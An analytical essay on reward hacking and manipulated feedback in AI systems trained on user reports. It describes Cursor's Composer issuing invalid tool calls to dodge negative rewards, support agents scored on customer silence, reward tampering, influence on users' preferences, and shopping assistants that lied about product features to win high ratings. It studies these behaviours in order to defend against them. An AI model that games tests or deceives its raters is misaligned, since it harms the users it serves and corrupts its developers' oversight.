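A system can also raise its average by keeping its failures from being counted. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI model, Composer, that reads and changes a programmer's files. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor collects interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The company's A/B tests track, among other things, whether Composer's edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages.

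Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to issue invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards.

Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce it without any plan. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Cursor had thrown away the examples with broken calls, so training never made those calls less likely, and they would have become a larger share of what Composer did on hard tasks.

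Suppose, for example, that Composer attempts 100 tasks, completing 90% of the 70 easy ones and 20% of the 30 hard ones, for a total of 69. If it instead issues broken calls on 25 of the hard tasks, it completes only 64, but Cursor scores only the other 75 tasks, so the measured success rate rises from 69% to 85%. The users whose tasks failed this way were probably annoyed, but their annoyance did not affect the training. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

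Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a flaw in the reward meant that it never stopped favouring further questions. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions, because users gave hearts when conversations ended. Both scoring rules changed how often the model asked questions, whether or not the user's request was clear.

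Researchers have documented many such shortcuts in simulations, but AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that these arose in a live product with real users. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A simulation records a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so every attempted hack becomes a bug report.

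This argument is only partly convincing because it assumes that the company will notice the hack. Cursor noticed the drop in edits because it was monitoring how often Composer made them. If a model chose a flattering moment to ask for feedback, its users might have no complaint and the company's charts might show only an improvement. The post is also Cursor's own account, and it doesn't give figures for how often Composer issued broken calls.

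### When silence counts as success

Companies that sell AI customer support agents have to decide how to count customers who stop replying. Many customers leave once they have their answer, so counting them all as failures would understate how often the agent succeeds. Several sellers count silence as success, at least under certain conditions.

Fin's pricing rules count a conversation as an "assumed resolution" if the customer is silent for 24 hours after the agent's last answer. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a help page for a competing product, sets the period at 72 hours. HubSpot also requires the agent to have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password. A conversation doesn't count as resolved if the customer asks for a human during that period, but it still can if an employee steps in unasked. If the customer complains after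 the 72 hours, HubSpot doesn't change the status.

According to Sher, a business can set Fin to collect information from a customer before handing them over to a person. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving that information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

This way of counting rewards an agent for discouraging complaints. Of the same 1,000 customers, 400 are dissatisfied. If only dissatisfied customers ask for more help, and 30% of them do, 120 conversations count as unresolved and the resolution rate is 88%. If the agent is so tiresome that half of those 120 customers give up, their conversations count as resolved and the rate rises to 94%. In a survey, customers who gave up would only be missing from the average.

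The waiting period may also end before the customer knows the outcome. A customer who is promised a refund within five working days has no reason to complain in the first 72 hours, even if the agent never issued it. Customers may also reply too early. In a thread on Intercom's forum, *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, Sean Meade of Fin's support team explains that Fin can treat "ok thanks" as confirmation and close the conversation. People often write this out of politeness, before they have tried the suggested fix.

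Intercom reverses the charge only if the customer returns to the same conversation, but someone whose problem comes back may well start a new one. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom user asks the company to report how often this happens and argues that silence isn't a very safe sign that the problem was solved. The user offers no data, but the concern seems reasonable because repeat contact was common even with T-Tech's better agent. Some of those customers may have had a new question, though.

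Some companies also use another AI model to check the agent's work. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity before a conversation counts as resolved, and an AI model must also rate the agent's response as relevant. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, and a language model must judge that the agent resolved the conversation. Such a check could catch an agent that avoided the question. But a model given only the conversation can't check whether a promised refund arrived, and a relevant and complete answer can still be false.

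Changing the definition can also raise the reported rate without any change in the agent's work. Zendesk distinguishes "verified" resolutions, where additional signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, from "contained" ones, where the agent handled the request without human involvement or follow-up. Its main resolution rate used to count only verified resolutions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate has also included contained ones since May 2026, which may increase the rate customers see. If a business had 350 verified and 250 contained resolutions among 1,000 conversations, its rate would rise from 35% to 60%. Zendesk still shows the two kinds separately and charges only for verified ones.

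These definitions show what the companies count. They aren't evidence that any company trains its agent to raise the count, or that many silent customers are dissatisfied.

### The FTC's rule on consumer reviews

Businesses were selecting favourable reviewers long before they had AI agents to do it for them. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a rule on consumer reviews that took effect that October. The law firm summary Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced* lists six kinds of conduct that the rule prohibits:

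- fake reviews and testimonials
- buying positive or negative reviews
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection
- review websites that look independent but belong to the company
- suppressing reviews
- fake signs of popularity on social media, such as false follower counts

When the FTC published the rule, the maximum penalty was $51,744 for each knowing violation.

The ban on buying reviews allows a business to reward customers for reviewing it, as long as the business doesn't require a particular opinion, even by implication. FTC staff give the example of a steakhouse that offers a $5 coupon to customers who tell it how much they loved their visit. The offer breaks the rule because it implies that only praise will earn the coupon.

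Some businesses wanted permission to pay for positive reviews if the reviewers disclosed the payment. The FTC (2024) refused, partly because shoppers who look only at the average star rating wouldn't see the disclosures. Selective invitations cause a similar problem, because shoppers can't tell from the reviews that the business never invited its unhappy customers to write one.

The ban on suppression covers groundless legal threats, physical threats and intimidation meant to prevent or remove a review. It also forbids a business from hiding reviews because they are negative while implying that its website shows most or all of the reviews it received.

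FTC staff say the rule doesn't specifically prohibit asking only happy customers for reviews, but that doing so could violate the FTC Act, the older and more general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. LexBlog, summarizing the FTC's guidance, tells marketers not to ask only the customers who are likely to write positive reviews.

NADA, an association of American car dealers, reads the rule more strictly. The rule exempts general requests for reviews from some of its provisions. NADA warns its members that a request sent only to customers they believe are happy would not qualify and could violate the rule. But the exemption applies to the provisions on fake and insider reviews, and an honest review from a real customer is neither, so the FTC staff's reading seems more plausible.

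The rule covers only reviews that appear on a website or platform. If a support agent invites only satisfied customers to post public reviews, the business that uses it could be violating the FTC Act. If the agent does the same with a private satisfaction survey, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody publishes the answers. It also doesn't apply to a thumbs-up that a developer uses only for training.

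## Why reporters cannot be sealed off from the system

A thermostat turns a heater on and off based on a thermometer's reading. If the thermometer sits in a locked box on the far side of the room, the heater can change the reading only by warming the room, so a high reading is good evidence that the room is warm. The box isolates the measurement, meaning that the measured system can affect it only through the outcome being measured.

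A developer can't isolate a customer in this way, partly because the system has to communicate with her to provide the service. A tutoring system teaches by explaining, and a support agent has to ask what is wrong and tell her which cable to unplug. Even an agent that repairs a server in the background has to find out what she wants and tell her when it has finished.

A reporter needs information before she can report anything, and much of it comes from the system. If an AI system prepares her tax return, she can't tell whether it claimed the right deductions, so she relies on its summary until the tax office replies. A developer who withheld the summary would get a report free of the system's influence, but it would be little more than a guess.

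Cutting off contact between an AI system and the people who report on its results would stop the system from influencing them, but it would also stop the system from helping them. An AI tutor can only teach a student who reads its messages, and it can use those same messages to flatter her. The developer can shorten or restrict the conversation, but a system with enough freedom to word its messages helpfully can usually word them to please the reader too.

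### Two paths from action to report

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse problems of this kind with causal influence diagrams. Squares in these diagrams stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the reward it maximises, and circles for everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects. In a diagram of a customer survey, two paths would lead from the agent's action to the report:

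- action → outcome → report
- action → reporter's beliefs and feelings → report

An agent can influence a customer's report by repairing her connection, which changes the outcome she reports on. It can also influence the report through her beliefs and feelings, by praising her patience or telling her that a broken connection is fine.

The paths overlap, because the outcome affects what the reporter says only if she notices it or hears about it. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by keeping the reporter's beliefs out of the report, since the report would then no longer depend on the outcome.

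Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a score, or with the information that goes into it. In one of their examples of the second kind, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. A customer who gives five stars because an agent misled her also supplies false information, but the agent didn't need a bug, because customers normally believe a plausible account. If the developer then trains a reward model on her rating, the agent has influenced the reward function too, and they call this feedback tampering.

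An agent's influence on the information counts as tampering only if it changes the relationship between the facts and the information beyond the range the developer intended. This presumably allows honest explanations.

An agent has less to gain from corrupting information that it also needs for its own work. If a robot and its reward function share one camera, taping a picture over the lens also blinds the robot. A support agent usually doesn't have this problem, because it can read the server logs itself and still do its job when the customer is confused about what happened.

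An arrow in the diagram means that one thing can affect another, but it doesn't show whether it does or how strongly. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to rule incentives out. If customers ignored everything an agent told them, the diagram would still include the path through their beliefs, even though the agent had no influence through it. The causal argument shows that a developer can't guarantee isolation, but the size of the resulting error has to be measured.

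### What access controls can protect

Once a customer has given a rating, developers can protect it by storing it where the agent has no permission to write and adding a digital signature that exposes later changes. They can also have a separate program send the survey, which gives the agent less control over who receives it and when. These controls can stop an agent from inventing five-star ratings, deleting bad ones or filling in the survey itself.

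None of this helps if the customer enters a misleading rating herself. Suppose an agent convinces her that a failed repair worked, and she gives it five stars. Her rating will be stored unaltered and correctly signed. An auditor who checked every step from her click to the developer's chart would find nothing wrong, because the agent influenced her before she clicked.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents improve, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Human reporters are even harder to protect, because the developer has deliberately given the agent a way to talk to them, so it can reach them without getting around any defence.

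The paper's proposals try to remove the incentive to tamper instead of the opportunity. In one, the agent maximises the reward function that its user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Nothing the agent does can change that hypothetical feedback, so it gains nothing by swaying the user. But the agent has to predict the feedback, and with customers it would have to predict what each one would have said after a conversation that never took place. Two later ideas, path-specific objectives and decoupled approval, also leave the agent able to influence the reporter but try to stop training from rewarding it for doing so.

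### When the system changes the reporter's standards

Besides affecting the customer's view of the result, a system can change the standards by which she judges it. Suppose a writing assistant gradually gets a user accustomed to its style. After a year she rates its drafts higher than she did at first, although the drafts are the same. She isn't mistaken about any fact, so it is hard to say whether the assistant now serves her better or has just made her easier to satisfy.

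*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI agent's task contains the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change her cognitive state.

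In the main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing the content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more of it at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his natural state. The table gives the totals over three steps.

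| Whose judgement counts | Content at every step | No content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If the system maximises Bob's approval at each moment, summed over *H* steps, constant content scores 100*H* − 200 and no content scores 10*H*. Converting him therefore scores higher whenever there are at least three steps, because his later approval outweighs his dislike of the first step. If only his final judgement counts, converting him scores higher even with a single step, because he then evaluates that step as a convert.

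A survey at the end of a conversation resembles the final judgement, since the customer answers with whatever views she holds by then. Carroll and colleagues similarly compare the final judgement to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. They describe the final judgement as carte blanche for influence, because it ignores everything the person thought beforehand.

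A developer could use the person's earlier preferences instead, which gives the right answer for Bob if he starts in his natural state. However, people often have good reasons to change their minds. The paper describes a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie, a user, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because a user whom the system has kept from changing will still ask for the same thing.

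A system that follows someone's earlier preferences can also make them miserable. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that acts on this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he turns out to hate it and rates every further step at −10.

The remaining option is to judge by idealised preferences, such as those the person would have with better information or without cognitive biases. Somebody then has to decide which version of the person is the ideal one. Carroll and colleagues show why this is difficult with a second story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with Bob as he was before the influence and with Diana as she was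 after it. But the numbers in the two stories are exactly the same, so no formula that uses only the numbers can do both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits influence people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. This protects Bob but also forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Another rule uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system. That is a poor fit for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change how someone thinks.

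The numbers for Bob are invented, and a critic could say that −100 understates his objection to losing his own judgement. Over ten steps, his initial objection would have to exceed 800 to outweigh the later approval. Carroll and colleagues answer that if Bob may raise his objection because of what comes later, the converted Bob may raise his approval for the same reason, and each would keep raising his number to outweigh the other's. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes better numbers will settle the matter. The example does not show how often real systems change people this much.

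A single support conversation probably doesn't change a user's standards for long. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of an AI's effect on political attitudes had disappeared within months. Lasting changes are more plausible with a companion, tutor or writing assistant that someone uses every day, because the influence can be renewed before it fades. With such products, the developer may not be able to tell whether the system helped a user, even from an accurate report of what she now thinks.

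### What medical trials show about influence on reports

Doctors also judge their work partly by what patients tell them, and a patient's expectations can affect how much better she feels. Blinding has been a standard safeguard against this since around 1950. In a blinded drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, which looks the same but lacks the active ingredient. No patient knows which she has received.

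Patients in a blinded drug trial are still open to influence. Both groups may feel better because someone is treating them, but this should improve their reports about equally and cancel out when researchers compare the groups. Blinding works because chemists can remove a drug's active ingredient and leave everything else the same.

Blinding is much harder when the treatment is a conversation. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) gives psychotherapy as an example of a treatment for which blinding may be impossible, and an AI support agent also works through conversation. A developer can hide from users which version of a chatbot they have, as in an ordinary A/B test, but if one version flatters more, its users still receive the extra flattery.

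#### An asthma trial

Wechsler and colleagues (2011) tested how far patients' reports can differ from measurements. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes their trial of 46 asthma patients, who stopped taking their usual medication three days before the tests. The researchers compared albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, with a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. They measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs and asked them how much relief they felt.

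| Treatment | Improvement in measured lung function | Relief that patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | about 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | about 7.5% | 46% |
| No treatment | about 7.5% | 21% |

The placebo inhaler improved lung function no more than no treatment did, yet patients reported more than twice as much relief with it. The drug improved lung function nearly three times as much as the placebo, but the relief patients reported was only five percentage points higher. Anyone who relied on the patients' reports alone would have concluded that the drug and the placebo worked about equally well.

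Feeling less breathless is valuable in itself, so if relief was the outcome the patients wanted, the sham treatments partly succeeded. But their reports were misleading as evidence about the lungs, which matters because untreated asthma can be dangerous even when a patient feels fine.

Patients can also notice benefits that an instrument misses. *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?* describes a study of 34 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease who inhaled a mist of salt water. Their average breathlessness fell from 3.9 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale with an active nebuliser, but only from 3.5 to 3.3 with a placebo nebuliser. Measured lung function didn't improve in either group. If expectation alone had caused the relief, it should have been similar with both devices. The study was small, but it suggests that a patient's report can be right even when it disagrees with a measurement.

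#### Comparing blinded and unblinded trials

One small trial can't show how large the distortion usually is, so researchers have collected many trials of similar treatments and checked whether the unblinded ones found larger benefits.

Wood and colleagues (2008) examined 1,346 trials from 146 published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). According to *Meta-epidemiology*, they found exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes when trials lacked proper blinding or when staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* reports that Savović and colleagues later estimated the exaggeration from inadequate double-blinding at 13%. The exaggeration was not statistically significant for deaths and other objective outcomes. One would expect this pattern if patients' and doctors'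 beliefs were affecting the reports.

Moustgaard and colleagues' study, known as MetaBLIND, points the other way. It covers 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, and it improves on earlier work by separating the blinding of patients from that of doctors and of the people who assess the results. The researchers also wrote to the authors of some trials to find out who had been blinded. They then compared unblinded with blinded trials using a ratio of odds ratios:

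ratio = odds ratio in unblinded trials / odds ratio in blinded trials

Moustgaard and colleagues divided the odds ratio in unblinded trials by the odds ratio in blinded trials. An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment helped, so a result below 1 means that unblinded trials found a larger benefit. For patient-reported outcomes, the result was 0.91 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 1.34), and they found no evidence of an average difference.

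That interval rules out little. Suppose half of untreated patients stay ill, and blinded trials find an odds ratio of 0.70 for staying ill with treatment. The treatment then reduces the share who stay ill from 50% to about 41%, a benefit of 9 percentage points. Unblinded trials would show a benefit of 11 points at a ratio of 0.91, and 20 points or 2 points at the ends of the interval. The result is compatible with no distortion, but also with one that doubles the apparent benefit.

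The interval is wide partly because only 18 meta-analyses had patient-reported outcomes, and in those only 33 of 132 trials had blinded their patients. Unblinded trials may also differ from blinded ones in other ways. But Moustgaard and colleagues expect poor methods elsewhere in a trial to make the effect of blinding look larger, so those differences do not easily explain the result.

Other parts of MetaBLIND are harder to reconcile with the earlier studies. When observers judged the outcome, the ratio was 1.01, with a narrower interval from 0.86 to 1.18, and it didn't fall as the judgements became more subjective. Effects were also about the same in trials described as double-blind as in the others, which conflicts more directly with Savović and colleagues' 13%. However, observers do not receive the treatment, so these results are weaker evidence about customers than the result for patients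 is.

Further studies haven't settled the disagreement:

- *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health* found no notable differences between trials at low risk of bias and the rest, for either subjective or objective outcomes.
- *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers 224 trials in oral health, found that effect sizes were 0.19 larger when trials didn't blind both patients and assessors.
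- *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* reviewed 80 comparisons of this sort. For subjective outcomes with a yes-or-no result, four of the five that examined double-blinding found larger effects when it was inadequate or unclear.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) searched the literature again in *The impact of blinding on trial results* because the findings were so inconsistent. A conference abstract with the same title covers 47 studies and concludes, with low certainty, that unblinded trials may slightly overestimate effects.

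#### What the disagreement implies for AI systems

The average distortion from patients knowing their treatment is probably small, perhaps around a tenth in the odds ratio, and it may be zero. But the distortion may vary widely between treatments. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found that when patients weren't blinded, effects on subjective outcomes were larger by 0.63 standard deviations in acupuncture trials and 0.17 in others. Acupuncture involves more contact with a practitioner than taking a pill, which could explain the difference. However, the overall estimate for subjective outcomes came from only two studies with conflicting results, and its interval just included zero.

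These results also cover only part of the influence an AI system can have on its users. They compare patients who know which treatment they received with patients who don't. A charming doctor can improve the reports of both groups, and the comparison won't detect that effect. Charm of this kind may account for most of an AI system's influence on its users.

Drugs are not trained on patients' ratings. A drug's influence on beliefs is a side effect of how people think about medicine, and it stays roughly the same from one batch to the next. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on reports can strengthen an AI system's influence. The medical evidence therefore gives some reassurance about reports on a system that no one has trained or selected to earn favorable ones, but it can't set an upper limit on the influence of a system that has been trained or selected that way.

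### How much isolation is possible

A defender of human reports can accept that reporters can't be sealed off from the system and still argue that their reports are useful. Isolation is a matter of degree. Even a thermometer in a box isn't perfectly isolated, since a heater can blow hot air at it. A developer only needs a measurement that depends much more on the outcome than on the system's influence.

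Some services can almost seal off the people who report on their results. A spam filter does nearly all its work without communicating with the user, who judges it by the messages in her inbox. A route planner has to tell the driver where to turn, but it doesn't need to comment on how well the trip went. Developers can remove most of the conversation from such services without making them much less useful.

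Restricting communication does more harm when the AI is a support agent. Suppose an agent that converses freely solves 80 of 100 customers' problems and persuades 15 of the other 20 customers to report success. If everyone with a solved problem also reports success, the developer counts 95 successes. If the developer instead limits the agent to a fixed set of messages, suppose it solves 70 problems and only 5 of the other 30 customers wrongly report success, for a count of 75. The restriction reduces the error in the count from 15 to 5 but leaves ten more customers with unsolved problems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the developer will use the count. It could be worthwhile to restrict the agent for a small sample of customers and use their reports to check the rest.

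The reply is also strong when a report concerns a fact that the customer can check for herself. An agent may persuade her that it handled her complaint with great care, but it will struggle to persuade her that a refund has arrived when her bank account, which the agent doesn't control, shows that it hasn't. Her check covers only that fact, so a correct report that the refund arrived doesn't show that the amount was right or that she wasn't also entitled to a replacement.

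People also notice bad service, and a system that relies on tricks can lose them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click but leaves the user disillusioned and less likely to click later. A system will choose clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but avoid it if it plans further. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. The same mechanism can deter a support agent from using tricks, provided that customers discover the failure and can still report it, and that the developer can connect the report to the original conversation. Developers can make this more likely by asking customers again after the result is known.

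The reply therefore holds best for services with a plain result that customers soon see for themselves, such as a restored internet connection or a delivered parcel. It is much weaker for legal advice, therapy, tutoring and technical work that the customer can't inspect. Even experiencing the outcome directly isn't always enough, since the asthma patients were reporting on their own breathing.

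## Asking people later, once results are known

A customer who gives five stars to a repair that didn't work will often find out within days that it failed. If the developer asks her again then, she will probably give a lower rating, and a system trained on these later ratings would be rewarded less for misleading her. Her first rating, given at the end of the conversation, is an immediate report, and her second, given after she has learned something about the outcome, is a hindsight report.

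In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on AI shopping assistants. Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be costly and ethically difficult, so the researchers trained the assistants on simulated customers, who learned a simulated outcome before judging the service.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

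Shopping advice is useful to a customer only if it leads to a good purchase. If she rates the advice before she has used the product, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the value she predicts the foresight value. Like the apparent value in Lang and colleagues' model, it is an average weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. The hindsight value instead uses probabilities from a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions.

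Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The specifications for the cheapest model don't give its resolution, and only 20% of such televisions have 8K. If the assistant assures her that this one does, she may become 90% sure of it. The foresight value of buying it, which uses her 90% belief, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value, which uses the actual 20% rate, is still 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

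The assistant can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, as the developer intends. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but if the developer leaves the conversation out of its prompt, the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

Asking the customer later protects only her view of the outcome. She still remembers the conversation when she gives her rating, so she can reward flattery even after learning that the purchase was poor. Hindsight also doesn't help if the system has changed her standards, because she will judge the outcome by the new ones.

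### Training on simulated hindsight

In the main experiment, each simulated customer could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant had access to every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer needed one particular feature, and some also wanted the lowest price. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customers and served as the world model. The assistants were two smaller Llama models.

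The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two stores and said which service she preferred. She chose right after the conversations for training on immediate feedback, and after learning how her purchases had turned out for training on hindsight. Each assistant trained on 10,000 such comparisons.

Liang and colleagues measured the real result with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $800 scores 0.8.

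| How Llama-2-7B was trained | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Most of them had given the assistant five stars out of five.

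In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two models had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but its specifications didn't mention resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that the $1,010 model had 8K, and she bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

Hindsight training worked nearly as well when the small model predicted the outcomes, although its predictions were less accurate. This supports the claim that the method tolerates errors in the world model. But whether a television has a certain feature is easier to predict than the effects of legal advice or therapy. Developers also can't assume that an accurate world model will stay accurate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a model's estimates of a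 hazard were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's preferences moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation.

The customers in the hindsight training usually had limited information about the outcome, which let the assistant deceive them in another way. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the assistant told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and its racks were adjustable. Her true utility was 0.81 because she had paid $180 too much, but she would never find this out by using the dishwasher. Liang and colleagues present the case as a failure of partial hindsight. When they gave simulated customers full information, satisfaction and true utility matched more closely, but real shoppers seldom learn much about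 the products they didn't buy.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people to compare two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about that feature or prices before deciding whether to buy. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

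Next, the researchers told buyers whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

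The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 100 people per assistant. A developer who had only these ratings could not have told the two assistants apart, although by the true utility measure one of them left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The hindsight ratings differ by more than a point. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not detectably for the other. This suggests that an immediate rating can be informative as long as the assistant is honest.

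The study has several limits. Participants picked their questions from a short menu, and the researchers had generated the replies in advance, so the assistants couldn't respond to a participant's doubts. The 200 people also tested each assistant on only ten sets of replies. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training consistently did better across the scenarios, which makes a fluke less likely.

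The purchases were also imaginary. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and lost nothing by choosing badly. Each requirement was easy to check, and buyers learned the truth within minutes from researchers who had no reason to mislead them. The study therefore shows what people report when they have clear and reliable information about the outcome. Customers often don't have such information, even after waiting.

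People who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant could wrongly talk them out of buying without their ever finding out. If it talked everyone out of buying, nobody would return anything, and its true utility would be 0, better than the −0.16 of the assistant trained on immediate feedback. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot similarly learned to steer users away from bookings it couldn't make.

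Neither assistant had trained on reports from real people. To check the simulated customers, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios from the training set. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer. This is encouraging, but ten matches would still happen about 6% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 75%. The comparison also covered preferences given right after the conversations, so it doesn't show that the simulation predicts how people feel once they know the outcome.

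### When a later report can correct an earlier one

A delay helps only if the customer can see the outcome before she reports again. She will find out whether a parcel arrived, but a tax adviser's mistake may stay hidden unless the tax office checks the return. In Lang and colleagues' example, a user who reads only a server log is no better informed a month later if she still has only the log.

She also has to learn the outcome from a source the system doesn't control, such as her bank statement if she is waiting for a refund. A message from the support agent that the refund "has been processed" is no better evidence than the agent's first assurance.

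Finally, she has to connect the outcome to the system's work. If her internet fails again a week after the agent repaired it, she may blame the agent, the weather or her old router. She may also blame the agent for a new fault it didn't cause, in which case the delay makes her report less accurate.

A small calculation shows how reliably all this has to happen. Suppose an agent has failed to repair a connection. If it admits this, the customer gives it two stars. If it claims success, she gives five stars if she never finds out and one star if she does. Let *d* be the probability that she discovers the failure and blames the agent before she reports. The false claim then earns an average of

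5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*

This is more than two stars whenever *d* is below 75%. If each of the three conditions independently holds in 90% of cases, *d* is 73% and the false claim still earns slightly more than honesty. But its advantage shrinks from three stars to less than a tenth of a star, so a weak additional signal in favour of honesty could reverse it.

This is difficult partly because a star rating can't go below one. If the developer scored a discovered lie at −10 instead, lying would stop raising the expected score once *d* reached 20%.

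The developer also has to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that the error from asking too early shrinks exponentially as the evaluator sees more of what follows. Their model divides time into steps, and the value of each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before. If the customer has seen *N* steps after the interaction, then

largest possible effect of what she hasn't seen yet = *γ*^(*N*+1) × largest possible difference in total value

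With *γ* at 0.9, the unseen part can account for up to 90% of the largest possible difference if she reports immediately, 25% if she waits twelve steps and 7% if she waits twenty-four. This result covers only consequences that haven't happened yet and assumes she notices everything that already has.

### How waiting can fail

Many effects are too small or too gradual for one person to notice. If an AI tutor explains fractions slightly worse than another tutor would, the student has nothing to compare it with. Neither does a customer whose AI agent finds her a decent insurance policy but not the best one.

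The system may also stay in contact with people until the survey. A support agent could tell a customer on the third day that banks are often slow with refunds, and on the sixth that her case is going well. If the developer trains the agent on reports from the seventh day, training will reinforce whatever messages keep customers patient until then.

People who are asked again later may have learned nothing new in the meantime. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial in which people had one session with a chatbot that tried to change how they thought about a past relationship, while a control group only completed a survey. Straight afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot's users said they had experienced a sudden insight, against 19.3% of the control group. A week later the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. The feeling of insight mostly lasted, which matters if it helped people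 recover. But someone wouldn't find out within a week that her insight was false, so its persistence isn't evidence that it was true.

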